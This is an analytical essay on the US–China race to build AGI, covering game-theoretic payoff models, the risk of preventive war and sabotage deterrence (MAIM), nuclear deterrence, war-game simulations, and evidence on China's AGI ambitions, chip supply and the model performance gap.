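Someone who considers a Chinese victory as bad as a catastrophe should let the risk more than quadruple for a better chance of winning. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would preserve four fifths of the value of an American one should not let the risk go much above 15 per cent, even if the two agree completely about the technology. The advocates' argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that an authoritarian winner would be far worse. Anyone who thinks permanent tyranny worse than extinction, which means a negative *v*, can justify still higher risks. At *v* = −1, racing is worthwhile at any risk short of certainty.

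The calculation's biggest omission is China's response. If China responds by racing too, the US chance of winning falls back to 0.5, but the extra risk remains. For every value of *v* in the table, racing would then be worthwhile only if the risk stayed below 10 per cent, its level before anyone raced.

The calculation also leaves out war and the possibility that nobody builds AGI, and it treats every catastrophe as equally bad. It sets the value of victory at 1, which ignores the chance that the winners use their AI to rule their own country. Counting any of these would usually lower the risk worth taking. But if an American lead made safety easier, as Anthropic expects, *r* might hardly rise, and racing would look much better.

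### The rival who races anyway, and the leader who wants to

The most serious reply to all these models is that China may race whatever the United States does. The writer niplav made the general claim in the title of a 2024 post, *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing*. One commenter on *The Hopium Wars* argued that if the United States is highly confident that China will race regardless, racing could be its best strategy even if an AI takeover is very likely. This argument is sound, because in a trust dilemma a country that expects its rival to race should race too.

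The assumption changes the worked example considerably. Suppose that China races in any case, that its haste alone puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent, and that the United States has a 0.2 chance of winning if it holds back and an even chance if it races. Racing is then worthwhile up to a total risk of 68 per cent at *v* = 0, 36 per cent at *v* = 0.5 and 25 per cent at *v* = 0.8, all well above the limits in the table. But even if China is certain to race, the United States should stay out when a Chinese victory is valued at 0.8 and joining the race would raise the risk from 20 to 30 per cent.

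Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do about a rival who is certain to race. They note that holding back could be right even then, because extinction may be far worse than a rival's dominance. But they mainly argue that such certainty is unrealistic, because a country's choices affect what its rival does. If the US raced, it would give China a reason to race and make restraint look hopeless, while a US government that held back could still use diplomacy or deterrence. This argument is persuasive as long as China has not already committed itself to racing, which game theory cannot determine and specialists on China would have to judge.

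Other commenters doubted that people who race to build AGI must believe they can control it. A government might want a dangerous system in a sealed laboratory to find out how dangerous it is before a hostile state has one. Warnings would then backfire, because the more frightening the system sounded, the more urgently the government would want to study it. But a government would have this motive only if it expected the laboratory to contain the system.

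Another difficulty is that the leaders who make a country's decisions may not want what its citizens want. A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* remarked that for a person in power, building superintelligence quickly could make the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. Suppose that citizens consider a catastrophe nine times as bad as victory is good, while an ageing leader gives the two equal weight. Under the post's formula, a risk of 20 per cent then puts the citizens in a trust dilemma and the leader in a prisoner's dilemma, even though both accept the same facts. The post's author doubted that government leaders think about living longer when they set AI policy, but thought that the heads of AI companies very well might.

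Tegmark argues that neither the American government nor the CCP has an interest in letting one of its own companies build a machine that would remove it from power. He therefore expects each to hold back out of self-interest once its leaders understand the danger, even without a promise from the other. But another of his readers replied that leaders may knowingly accept some chance of losing control if they believe the alternative is the other side's victory. In that case, self-interest will restrain each government only if it has some assurance about the other.

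## Strategic analysis and simulations: whether a race could lead to war

The payoff tables give each government two moves, racing and holding back, but a government that is losing the race could also try to stop the leader by sabotage or force. Critics argue that a national AGI project would push China towards this option. Chinese leaders would read a huge American project as a bid for dominance and conclude that they had only a short time to act before the American advantage became permanent. Sabotage or an attack would then look less dangerous to them than waiting.

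Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, writes about "preemptive war" in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. Scholars usually keep that term for striking first when an enemy attack seems imminent, and he is describing a preventive attack. He thinks the usual reasons to expect restraint are weaker in an AI race than they were in the Cold War. The Cold War superpowers had years to develop ideas such as mutually assured destruction and to start talks between their armed forces, whereas the balance in AI can change within weeks or months.

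### What each step needs

The first step requires China to be able to detect the project. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a short version of Katzke and Futerman's paper, argues that secrecy would probably fail. Foreign intelligence services could track electricity use and notice where well-known researchers had moved, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to foreign powers. Some advocates, including the USCC and Amodei, have stated their aims publicly.

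The argument that a national project could lead to war also assumes that China would find it more threatening than what American companies already do. Advocates can reasonably reply that if private laboratories would reach AGI at about the same time anyway, cancelling the project would remove a provocation but leave the capability that Beijing has reason to fear. A national project adds to the danger mainly if it brings AGI sooner, puts the armed forces in charge, or removes any doubt about what the AI is for.

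The second step requires Chinese leaders to believe that AGI will give its first owner a decisive advantage, that it will come soon, and that they cannot catch up by other means. A government that expects to steal the model weights, or to build its own version a year later, has no reason to fear that it is running out of time to act.

For the third step, an attack must have a fair chance of working without starting a war worse than the outcome it prevents. Suppose the leader has a chance *q* of achieving dominance if left alone. An attack has a chance *s* of preventing that dominance and a chance *w* of starting a major war. If being dominated costs the attacker *L* and a major war costs it *C*, attacking pays only when

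*q* × *s* × *L* > *w* × *C*

With hypothetical values of 50 per cent for *q* and 40 per cent for *s*, the attack lowers the chance of being dominated from 50 to 30 per cent. If war and domination are equally bad, the attack makes sense only when the risk of a major war is below 20 per cent, or below 10 per cent if war is twice as bad. A strike that only delays the project is worth less, unless the attacker can use the extra time to catch up or negotiate.

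Katzke and Futerman argue that an attacker might hope to keep *w* low by choosing a limited attack, such as a cyberattack, a conventional strike on data centres and chip factories, or even the use of tactical nuclear weapons. They add that having a non-nuclear option may make an attack more likely, because the attacker can hope that the United States will not respond with its full nuclear force.

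### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base their strategy on this danger. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they object that a Manhattan Project for AGI assumes that rivals will accept lasting subordination, or a risk of human extinction, without trying to prevent it. Rivals have reason to interfere because the United States could use a superintelligence to dominate everyone else, and losing control of it would endanger the rivals' people too. *Superintelligence Strategy* also warns that officials who fear losing to China may accept a chance of 10% or more of losing control of the AI.

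As an alternative, Hendrycks and colleagues propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. They could begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort. Hendrycks and colleagues think the AI powers are already in this position, because a large AI project is relatively easy to disrupt. A government that understood this would not start a project its rivals were sure to wreck. The strategy also includes keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and competing in the ordinary economic and military uses of AI.

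MAIM appeals to opponents of the race because, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, mutual deterrence slows both countries, whereas a country in a race tries to slow its rival while speeding itself up. MAIM also doesn't require trust, which makes it easier to imagine between Washington and Beijing than a treaty.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak, however. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to respond to an attack, and a launched missile is hard to mistake for anything else. Under MAIM, a state threatens to strike first, against a project that has not yet harmed anyone, and at a point that the two sides may define differently. From outside, a training run for a better commercial model could look much like a bid for superintelligence. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) examines the nuclear analogy and its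 policy implications. In the RAND collection, Mueller considers how a country can keep rivals from attacking its AI programme. It can protect its facilities, threaten retaliation, or offer reassurance such as openness and shared technology. Threats to retaliate for cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations are hard to make credible, because the victim may be unable to prove who was responsible.

In an April 2025 post, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also doubt that sabotage would work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that covert sabotage may become harder over time as AI improves surveillance, and that projects may become very resistant to cyberattacks. States could then threaten only missile strikes, which would leave them in a dangerously unstable position.

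This points to a tension within MAIM. The threat is credible only if sabotage is likely to succeed and unlikely to cause a major war, but those conditions also make an actual attack worthwhile. Hendrycks and colleagues can answer that nobody would need to attack, because nobody would start the forbidden project. That answer works only if both governments agree on what is forbidden and can detect it. The essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* therefore proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. The RAND paper *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience. It proposes that the United States prepare for AI-enabled aggression without trying either to win the race or to slow it.

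### How likely a preventive attack is

Hendrycks and colleagues expect any state that bids for dominance to face sabotage. Researchers at RAND estimated a much lower risk of war. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2025 working paper by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the variables that make preventive war more or less tempting and applies them to AGI. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, works through three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

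If RAND is right, the danger of war is greater after the United States has won the race, when it has a monopoly to protect and a Chinese project is close behind. The attacker might well be the United States, whereas critics usually imagine China attacking an American project before it is finished. A state with AGI knows what it stands to lose and may already have better weapons because of AGI, while a state without it would have to risk war based on a forecast of what AGI will do. This is a serious difficulty for Aschenbrenner's plan to approach Beijing from a winning position, because the plan needs a way to respond if Beijing refuses.

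Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) make a similar criticism in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They write that Aschenbrenner seems to assume the United States can reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, and can then either frighten Beijing into accepting its rules or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government with acceptable losses.

Rendall and colleagues still doubt that preventive war is likely. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and strikes on data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power. Citing the RAND working paper and Wildeford and Delaney, they find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They allow an exception for a crisis in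 which one side gains clear evidence that the other's AI has begun an intelligence explosion. Governments have risked nuclear war before. According to AI Frontiers, President Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would escalate to nuclear war at between one in three and even, and went ahead with the confrontation.

Disbelief in powerful AI may not protect against war for long. Rendall and colleagues themselves quote Donald Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which is a slogan rather than a military assessment but suggests he is not indifferent to AI. Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, drew a further lesson from the RAND study. If leaders are more likely to attack when they believe in powerful AI, then experts who convince them of its importance may be making war more likely. The newsletter grants that most people would call it crazy to keep policymakers in the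 dark, but does not think this settles the matter. The problem applies more directly to advocates of the race than to its critics, because advocates want governments to believe in a decisive advantage and act on that belief.

Data centres have already become military targets. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Neither country has nuclear weapons, so the strikes are weak evidence of whether anyone would bomb a data centre in the United States or China, which both do.

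### Automated decisions, miscounted power and Taiwan

A race could also lead to a war that neither government planned. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to speed up the automation of weapons and leave people less time to decide in a crisis, until some state lets AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Several governments have promised to keep humans in charge of such decisions. But the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating them, and a weaker state that fears losing its forces might find automation attractive.

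Delegating decisions to an AI could sometimes improve them, because an AI does not panic. However, an AI short of superintelligence might miss things that people grasp intuitively. Rendall and colleagues cite the strategist Kenneth Payne, who argues that an AI programmed to treat opponents as rational actors might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. Adversaries can also manipulate today's AI systems, and officials who do not understand these weaknesses may rely on the systems too much.

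Brundage describes how automated forces could start what he calls a "flash war", a name based on the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. One side's system reacts to a supposed threat, the other side's reacts to that reaction, and the exchange does severe damage before anyone can stop it. Hotlines between leaders may be too slow to help. The risk comes from two armed forces automating in competition. Neither side needs to expect a decisive advantage from AI, so the risk remains even if the theory of the closing window is wrong. It also applies to plans that leave AGI to private companies, if the armed forces then buy and deploy what the companies build.

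Uncertainty about the balance of power could also make war more likely. Analysts can count missiles and aircraft, but they have no comparable way to measure AI capabilities, and Rendall and colleagues consider the existing tests imprecise and often wrong. One country might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its networks. Both sides could then choose war because each expects to win, though at least one would be mistaken. AI could add to the confusion by overwhelming decision-makers with data and by spreading convincing false information, some of it from third parties who want the two countries to fight.

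These pressures could most easily combine over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose disputed status already raises fears of a war between China and the United States. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to end in war. The fewer Taiwanese chips export controls allow China to buy, the less it loses if a war destroys the factories. This concern applies as much to Anthropic's plan as to a national project. How serious it is depends on how much AI matters to Beijing's decisions about Taiwan, which have older political causes.

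### Whether superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI would bring the kind of military advantage that could justify a race or an attack. In the RAND collection, he follows the strategist Thomas Schelling in explaining why nuclear weapons changed international politics. A nuclear power can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. The enemy has no reliable defence, and if the nuclear power has taken care to protect its weapons, the enemy cannot count on destroying them all. The nuclear power then has a secure second strike, meaning it can retaliate even after a nuclear attack.

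Fearon's example is North Korea. It has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and 2 per cent of China's, and its economy is tiny compared with theirs, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Before 1945, such a state would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. If economic size and the number of tanks matter so little in this case, then AGI could give the United States enormous growth and excellent drones and still not make it safe to invade China.

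AGI would therefore have to defeat the nuclear weapons themselves. If it could break into the computers that control a rival's missiles, Fearon argues, the rival could disconnect them from all outside networks. If it could build a perfect missile defence, the rival could smuggle small nuclear devices into the country in advance, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. An AGI that could also catch every smuggler "would really be something," he writes. He concedes he has no answer to an AI that can brainwash a country's leaders, but doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the five biggest problems in such a world.

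Fearon argues that some limits remain however intelligent an AI is. If a general privately tosses a coin to choose between two plans, an AI cannot know the result until the order goes out. A disarming strike requires a great many things to go right on the first attempt, and nobody can test it under real conditions. Fearon cites the researcher Edward Geist, who argues that no computer could combine readings from many sensors reliably enough to guarantee success. New weapons also need factories and trained crews, and getting thousands of people to change what they do takes time, however good the design.

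Aschenbrenner describes what individual technologies might achieve, such as sensors that find submarines and robot factories that build interceptors by the thousand. Fearon gives the most direct answer by asking whether an attacker could be confident that all these technologies would work together the first time. An attacker that destroyed 95 per cent of a rival's warheads could still lose several cities. Fearon's argument is stronger, at least for AI only moderately beyond human ability.

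His argument is a problem for the critics too. If superintelligence cannot disarm China, the United States has much less reason to race, but China also has much less reason to attack an American project. Katzke and Futerman avoid this problem because they accept the decisive advantage only for the sake of argument. Critics who believe the advantage is an illusion must explain why Beijing would go to war over it.

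They can answer that leaders act on what they believe. Mueller writes in the same collection that a state might attack because it wrongly thinks its rival is about to escape nuclear retaliation. Fearon himself allows that AGI might weaken today's second-strike forces, and that states would then build up their arsenals to restore them, which would be costly and could be dangerous. Even if deterrence survives in the long run, a rival may feel vulnerable in the meantime.

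Rendall and colleagues also make a broader reply to Fearon, who had asked how anyone could usefully define superintelligence if, by hypothesis, nobody can conceive of it. They answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. They suggest that people guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair warning against certainty, but it does not explain how an AI would get around missing information or an untested plan. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani treated it as an open question whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. If it did, they said, it could give one state an unrivalled ability to threaten and coerce others.

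Fearon worries more about AGI helping individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons, or spread distrust until governments can no longer act effectively. He thinks the United States and China could share an interest in limiting such capabilities, but that an agreement would be extremely difficult because the same AI would have so many beneficial uses.

### The case that faster development would be safer

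Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the RAND collection, reverses the usual criticism of the race by arguing that the greatest danger lies in the period before AGI, when everyone knows that something important is coming but nobody knows how close a rival is. She builds on Robert Jervis's account of the security dilemma, in which one state's measures for its own safety make other states feel less safe. If they cannot tell whether a new capability is for defence or attack, they assume the worst. Kreps attributes the repeated crises of the early nuclear age (1945 to 1962) to this kind of uncertainty. A shorter period of ambiguity would leave fewer opportunities for such mistakes.

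She also expects AGI itself to help. Governments could use it to forecast how an adversary would react to a blockade or sanctions, and to find risks in their own plans. Companies and states could keep separate systems but agree on common ways of testing them and presenting their results. Rivals might then reach similar estimates of where a crisis was heading. Kreps accepts that AI systems can make compounding errors, and that a state which opens up while its rival stays secret may put itself at a disadvantage. She thinks small, verifiable steps, such as tracking chips and energy use, could reduce that risk.

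Her argument does not support a secret national project, because it depends on a moderate level of transparency, enough for governments and competing companies to follow one another's progress. The racing proposals would make this harder. Aschenbrenner wants researchers constantly monitored in rooms built for secret work, while Kreps wants countries to treat AGI as shared infrastructure and not as "a secret weapon for whoever gets there first".

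Kreps also assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so there would be time to agree on tests and procedures even if development accelerated. Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is even roughly right, faster development would leave almost no time to build the transparency her argument requires.

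Better information prevents wars that start from mistakes, as Kreps hopes, but it can also make war more likely. A country that learns from an accurate forecast that it will be helpless within a year has a reason to attack. Her argument is stronger against critics who would simply slow everything down. A decade of slow, half-hidden progress could produce plenty of false alarms, so a slowdown needs transparency as much as a race does.

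### What simulation games add

Since nobody has observed a race to AGI between nuclear powers, some researchers have used role-playing games to study how people might behave in one. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games of Intelligence Rising over four years. Players act as governments and AI companies and make decisions about research and policy as AI becomes more capable, while facilitators guide the scenario.

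Races repeatedly made the simulated world less stable, and the interests of companies and their governments often diverged. Players reached international agreements, but these were not always robust. Cybersecurity was critical, and unexpected crises could dramatically change the course of AI development. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that international cooperation is crucial for reducing catastrophic risks.

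These games are good for finding gaps in a plan. A strategist writing alone decides how the opponent responds, but in a game another player decides, with different information, and may do something unwelcome. If agreements in the games keep failing for the same reason, diplomats learn which part of a real agreement needs strengthening. A game can also show how decisions that are each sensible lead to a crisis nobody wanted.

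The games cannot provide a probability of war. The 43 games share a basic design, so they are not 43 independent observations. The results also depend on the designers' assumptions about how fast AI improves and how dangerous it is, and racing will tend to go badly for players in a game that assumes rushed AI is dangerous. Unlike real leaders, players do not risk their own cities or answer to a party leadership or an electorate. The findings also rest on the judgement of facilitators, who may remember the dramatic sessions best.

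A stronger test would randomly assign groups to two versions of the game that differ only in whether the United States announces a national project or private companies lead. Observers who did not know the study's purpose could record how often the Chinese team turned to sabotage or force. The patterns from Intelligence Rising support a general warning about races, but without such a comparison they cannot show that a national project is more provocative than the current private race.

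## Whether China is racing, and how large the US lead is

Whether a US project would be wise depends on facts about China that game theory and war games can't provide. Writers on both sides tend to conflate four questions: whether China's leaders want AGI before the United States gets it, whether Chinese companies do, whether either has the means to build it, and whether an American lead would last. For example, founders in Beijing could pursue AGI, and even build it, while the party leadership has other priorities.

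### What China's leaders have committed to

In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. *An anon asks the question*, published by the newsletter ChinaTalk in early 2025, stages a debate between an imaginary Believer and a Skeptic. The Believer cites the 2030 goal as proof of long commitment. The Skeptic replies that Beijing was then mostly interested in facial recognition, surveillance, self-driving cars and factory automation. Its AI "megaproject" cost only $300 million and ended up funding dozens of small research projects.

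China's Politburo first used the term AGI in spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, when it stressed the technology's development. But the Chinese phrase, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI", a system that handles many tasks without necessarily matching people at them. A couple of months later, an article in the party's *People's Daily* explained the Politburo's statement in this second sense. The Believer finds it implausible that the leaders used the phrase at the peak of excitement about ChatGPT without thinking of human-level AI. The funding that followed supports the Skeptic's view. The industry ministry included the term in a funding round alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots. The projects planned data centres with 1,024 AI chips, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

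The AI+ Initiative, which Beijing set out in detail in August 2025, aims to spread AI through industry, science and public services. The China analyst Kyle Chan points out in his newsletter, High Capacity, that the initiative does not directly mention AGI. Xi Jinping also did not mention AGI when he called AI a strategic technology at a Politburo study session that year.

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature approved in March 2026 and which sets policy until 2030, does mention AGI. It tells officials to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", as translated in the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*. The post notes that this is less than half a sentence in a 140-page document and suspects that the drafters didn't really understand the term. Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and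 self-reliance* suggests that Beijing may have chosen the cautious verb "explore" because it doubts that ever larger models are the only route to general AI, or because it doesn't want to tie national strategy to a disputed concept. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) finds no near-term timeline in the wording and notes that much of the plan's language on AI repeats the AI+ policy almost word for word. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country whose developers had made seven of the 28 highest-scoring language models.

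Other passages of the plan show where AI ranks among Beijing's priorities. In Euclera's translation, the technologies for which the state will take "unconventional measures" include integrated circuits, machine tools and basic software. AI comes in the next section, with quantum technology and biotechnology. However, general intelligence appears in the plan more than once. A box on brain science lists building "a brain-inspired general intelligence system" as a task, which is a very different research programme from scaling language models.

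Some analysts think China is approaching AGI by a route that doesn't depend on giant American-style clusters. *Wuhan's AI Development*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes local AGI initiatives that expose AI to real-world problems, and treats them as part of "China's march to general AI". If that is right, the absence of such clusters is weaker evidence than it looks that China isn't racing. The Skeptic replies to similar claims that many past AI research programmes promised general intelligence and never produced it. A government that believed AGI was close would probably fund both the unproven route and the proven one.

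Nobody has gathered China's computing power in one place, which is the best evidence against a state-led race. ChinaTalk's Skeptic cites an estimate that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000. Their owners spread them across many small data centres, many of which sat partly idle. The Believer blames export controls, but those don't explain why nobody concentrated the chips China already had.

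China's new Five-Year Plan provides for a "nationwide integrated computing network", with common standards for pooling and scheduling capacity. Such a network lets many users share scattered data centres, which suits ordinary applications, but training a frontier model usually takes tens of thousands of closely connected chips. The network is therefore not an AGI project, although officials who can monitor and schedule the country's capacity would find it easier to start one.

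In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, his April 2026 testimony to a House committee, Chan says that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers. He describes a "Manhattan Project-like program" in China, but says its purpose is self-sufficiency in semiconductors. The Wire China also concludes that China doesn't appear to be racing towards AGI, and ChinaTalk sides with the Skeptic in its debate on the question, especially on government policy.

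A government can want AI for its army and police without trying to be the first to build AGI. Anthropic reports that the Chinese military is buying AI from commercial developers, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. This is a good reason to keep advanced chips from the Chinese military, whether or not Beijing is racing to AGI.

### What the companies want

Several heads of Chinese AI companies say openly that they want AGI. In statements ChinaTalk collected, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek calls it the company's destination, and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI calls it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (also called Z.ai), talks about researching superintelligence and leading the world. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, gives a commercial reason. He says wages make up half of the world's economic output, so AI with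 more than 80 per cent of human capabilities would create the world's largest industry. But Robin Li of Baidu thought current AI was far from AGI and that nobody yet knew how to get there.

The ambition has lasted. In January 2026, Zhipu and Tsinghua University held a summit in Beijing called AGI-Next, where Tang and Yang spoke alongside senior researchers from Alibaba and Tencent (ChinaTalk, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026). Later that year, according to CTech, Tang told Elon Musk on X that Zhipu could match Anthropic's Fable model before the first quarter of 2027.

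Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), written after China's main AI conference, says that Chinese laboratories define AGI as "smart enough to do human work" and regard it as one long-term goal among several, whereas some Americans imagine a conscious or godlike system. Asia Society thinks this difference may add to misunderstanding on both sides. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because AI that can do human work is close to what most people in this debate mean by AGI. Such AI would change economies and armies regardless of how its makers viewed it.

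Founders' hopes are weak evidence of the state's aims. After DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025, Liang met the premier and Xi. ChinaTalk's Believer takes this as serious recognition, while the Skeptic observes that hardware companies had the best seats and that the government's next work report again promoted practical applications. Asia Society reports that DeepSeek has since become partly state-owned and that its valuation rests on expected long-term state support. Beijing's stake in a company that aims to build AGI is stronger evidence than a meeting with Xi, but it doesn't show that Beijing shares that aim.

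### Money and chips

Alibaba announced that it would invest about $53 billion in AI infrastructure over three years, the largest such investment ever by a private Chinese company. Chan compares this with the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026 alone. The four American companies would spend an average of about $162 billion each that year, about nine times Alibaba's yearly average.

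Private investment is even more lopsided. It reached $285.9 billion in the United States in 2025, more than 20 times the disclosed Chinese figure, according to Stanford University's AI Index, as reported in Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. Stanford warns that the Chinese figure probably understates the country's spending, because much of it comes through the state. The Bank of China, for example, promised about $140 billion over five years, but that money also has to cover robotics, new materials, biomanufacturing and low-flying aircraft. It also averages only about $28 billion a year, compared with the $100 billion a year that backers of the American Stargate data centres intended to spend.

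Chips are the tighter constraint. Anthropic cites an analysis of company roadmaps in which Huawei produces 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent as much in 2027. Huawei is still growing, and Chan reports that it expects to make 750,000 of its latest chips in 2026, while its Chinese competitor Cambricon plans 500,000. The percentage falls because Nvidia is growing faster than Huawei and makes much stronger chips. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that Huawei's next chip can perform 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin.

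These numbers describe what two companies make, but Chinese developers can use more chips than Huawei makes because they also smuggle in American ones or rent them abroad. Anthropic's other figure, an American advantage of roughly 11 to 1 in total compute, comes from a study that assumes Washington tightens its controls.

China's great strength is electricity. Chan says that in four years it has added as much generating capacity as the entire US grid has. That would matter a lot if chips became plentiful, but for now Chinese companies have more power than their chips can use.

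### How far behind Chinese models are

Researchers usually measure the gap in months, counting from when an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score. Epoch AI, a research institute, does this with an index that combines many tests, and finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. In a newer analysis, it compares open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, but some leading Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen 4, are closed, so this comparison only approximates the gap between the countries.

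Two government bodies have made their own estimates of the US lead. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* describes tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The UK AI Security Institute compared Chinese open-weight models with older frontier models. Its estimate covers only cybersecurity tasks, which NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* does not mention.

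| Date | Who measured | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to about the end of 2025 | Epoch AI | Chinese and US models | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average |
| Spring 2026 | CAISI, in The Decoder | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading US models | About 8 months |
| July 2026 | UK AI Security Institute, in NDTV | Chinese open-weight and frontier models, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
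| September 2026 | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Open-weight and frontier models | 3 to 6 months |
| Autumn 2026 | Epoch AI, in Tom's Hardware | Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| Late November 2026 | Tom's Hardware | Chinese and Western models | Up to 9 months, a projection |

Newspapers often report percentages instead, which make the gap look much smaller. Stanford gave Anthropic's best model a lead of 2.7 per cent in March 2026 and declared the gap "effectively closed". *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews staff, 2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put it at about 3 per cent.

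A gap of a few per cent in index scores can correspond to a lag of several months. On Epoch's index, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released three days later, scored 158.2, which put the Chinese model 4 per cent behind. But Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5, higher than Kimi K2.6, five months earlier in November 2025. The margins of error are also wide enough to overlap, since Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 goes up to 159.3 and its range for GPT-5.5 starts at 155.4.

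Evaluators also disagree about whether the gap is growing. CAISI thinks it is widening, while an independent index from the firm Artificial Analysis showed it holding fairly steady. The Decoder suspects CAISI of having a political agenda, and as a US agency it may well have one. But CAISI also used private tests, which developers cannot prepare for, and DeepSeek's model did worse on these than the company's report suggested. DeepSeek had claimed near parity with the American models of early 2026, but CAISI placed its model closer to GPT-5, released in August 2025.

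Single releases shift the rankings a lot. In June, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 seemed to match Claude Opus 4.8 at long autonomous tasks, and Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) called China's progress one of the biggest unknowns in AI security. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index but had dropped to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). By late November, the best Chinese model scored 47 on that index and the best American one 65, though Artificial Analysis had meanwhile changed its method in ways that hurt Chinese models.

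These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. American companies sometimes withhold their strongest models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, so the real American lead may be longer than the comparisons suggest. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories are also starting to withhold their best models.

Most of the 2026 estimates are consistent with a US lead of four to nine months, well short of the 12 to 24 months in Anthropic's favourable scenario. That is also too short for Aschenbrenner's version of the safety argument, because the six-month pause he imagines would use up most, and possibly all, of the lead.

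### What export controls have done to the gap

Anthropic and Chan agree that export controls have slowed Chinese laboratories by limiting their access to compute. Chinese executives say the same, and one at a large cloud company called the effect of American chip supplies "huge, really huge". Anthropic and Chan disagree about what happens later.

Chan argues that US export controls may speed up China's chip industry in the medium and long term. In 2014 Beijing was already aiming to lead in semiconductors by 2030, but he says two American decisions made the effort urgent. The first Trump administration cut Huawei off from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and stopped China from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. The Biden administration then restricted AI chips and more chip-making tools in 2022 and 2023. Nvidia held at least 90 per cent of the Chinese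 AI chip market before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese chips had nearly 41 per cent. Anthropic replies that Beijing was spending heavily on chips years before the controls, and that there is little evidence its efforts will threaten the American lead.

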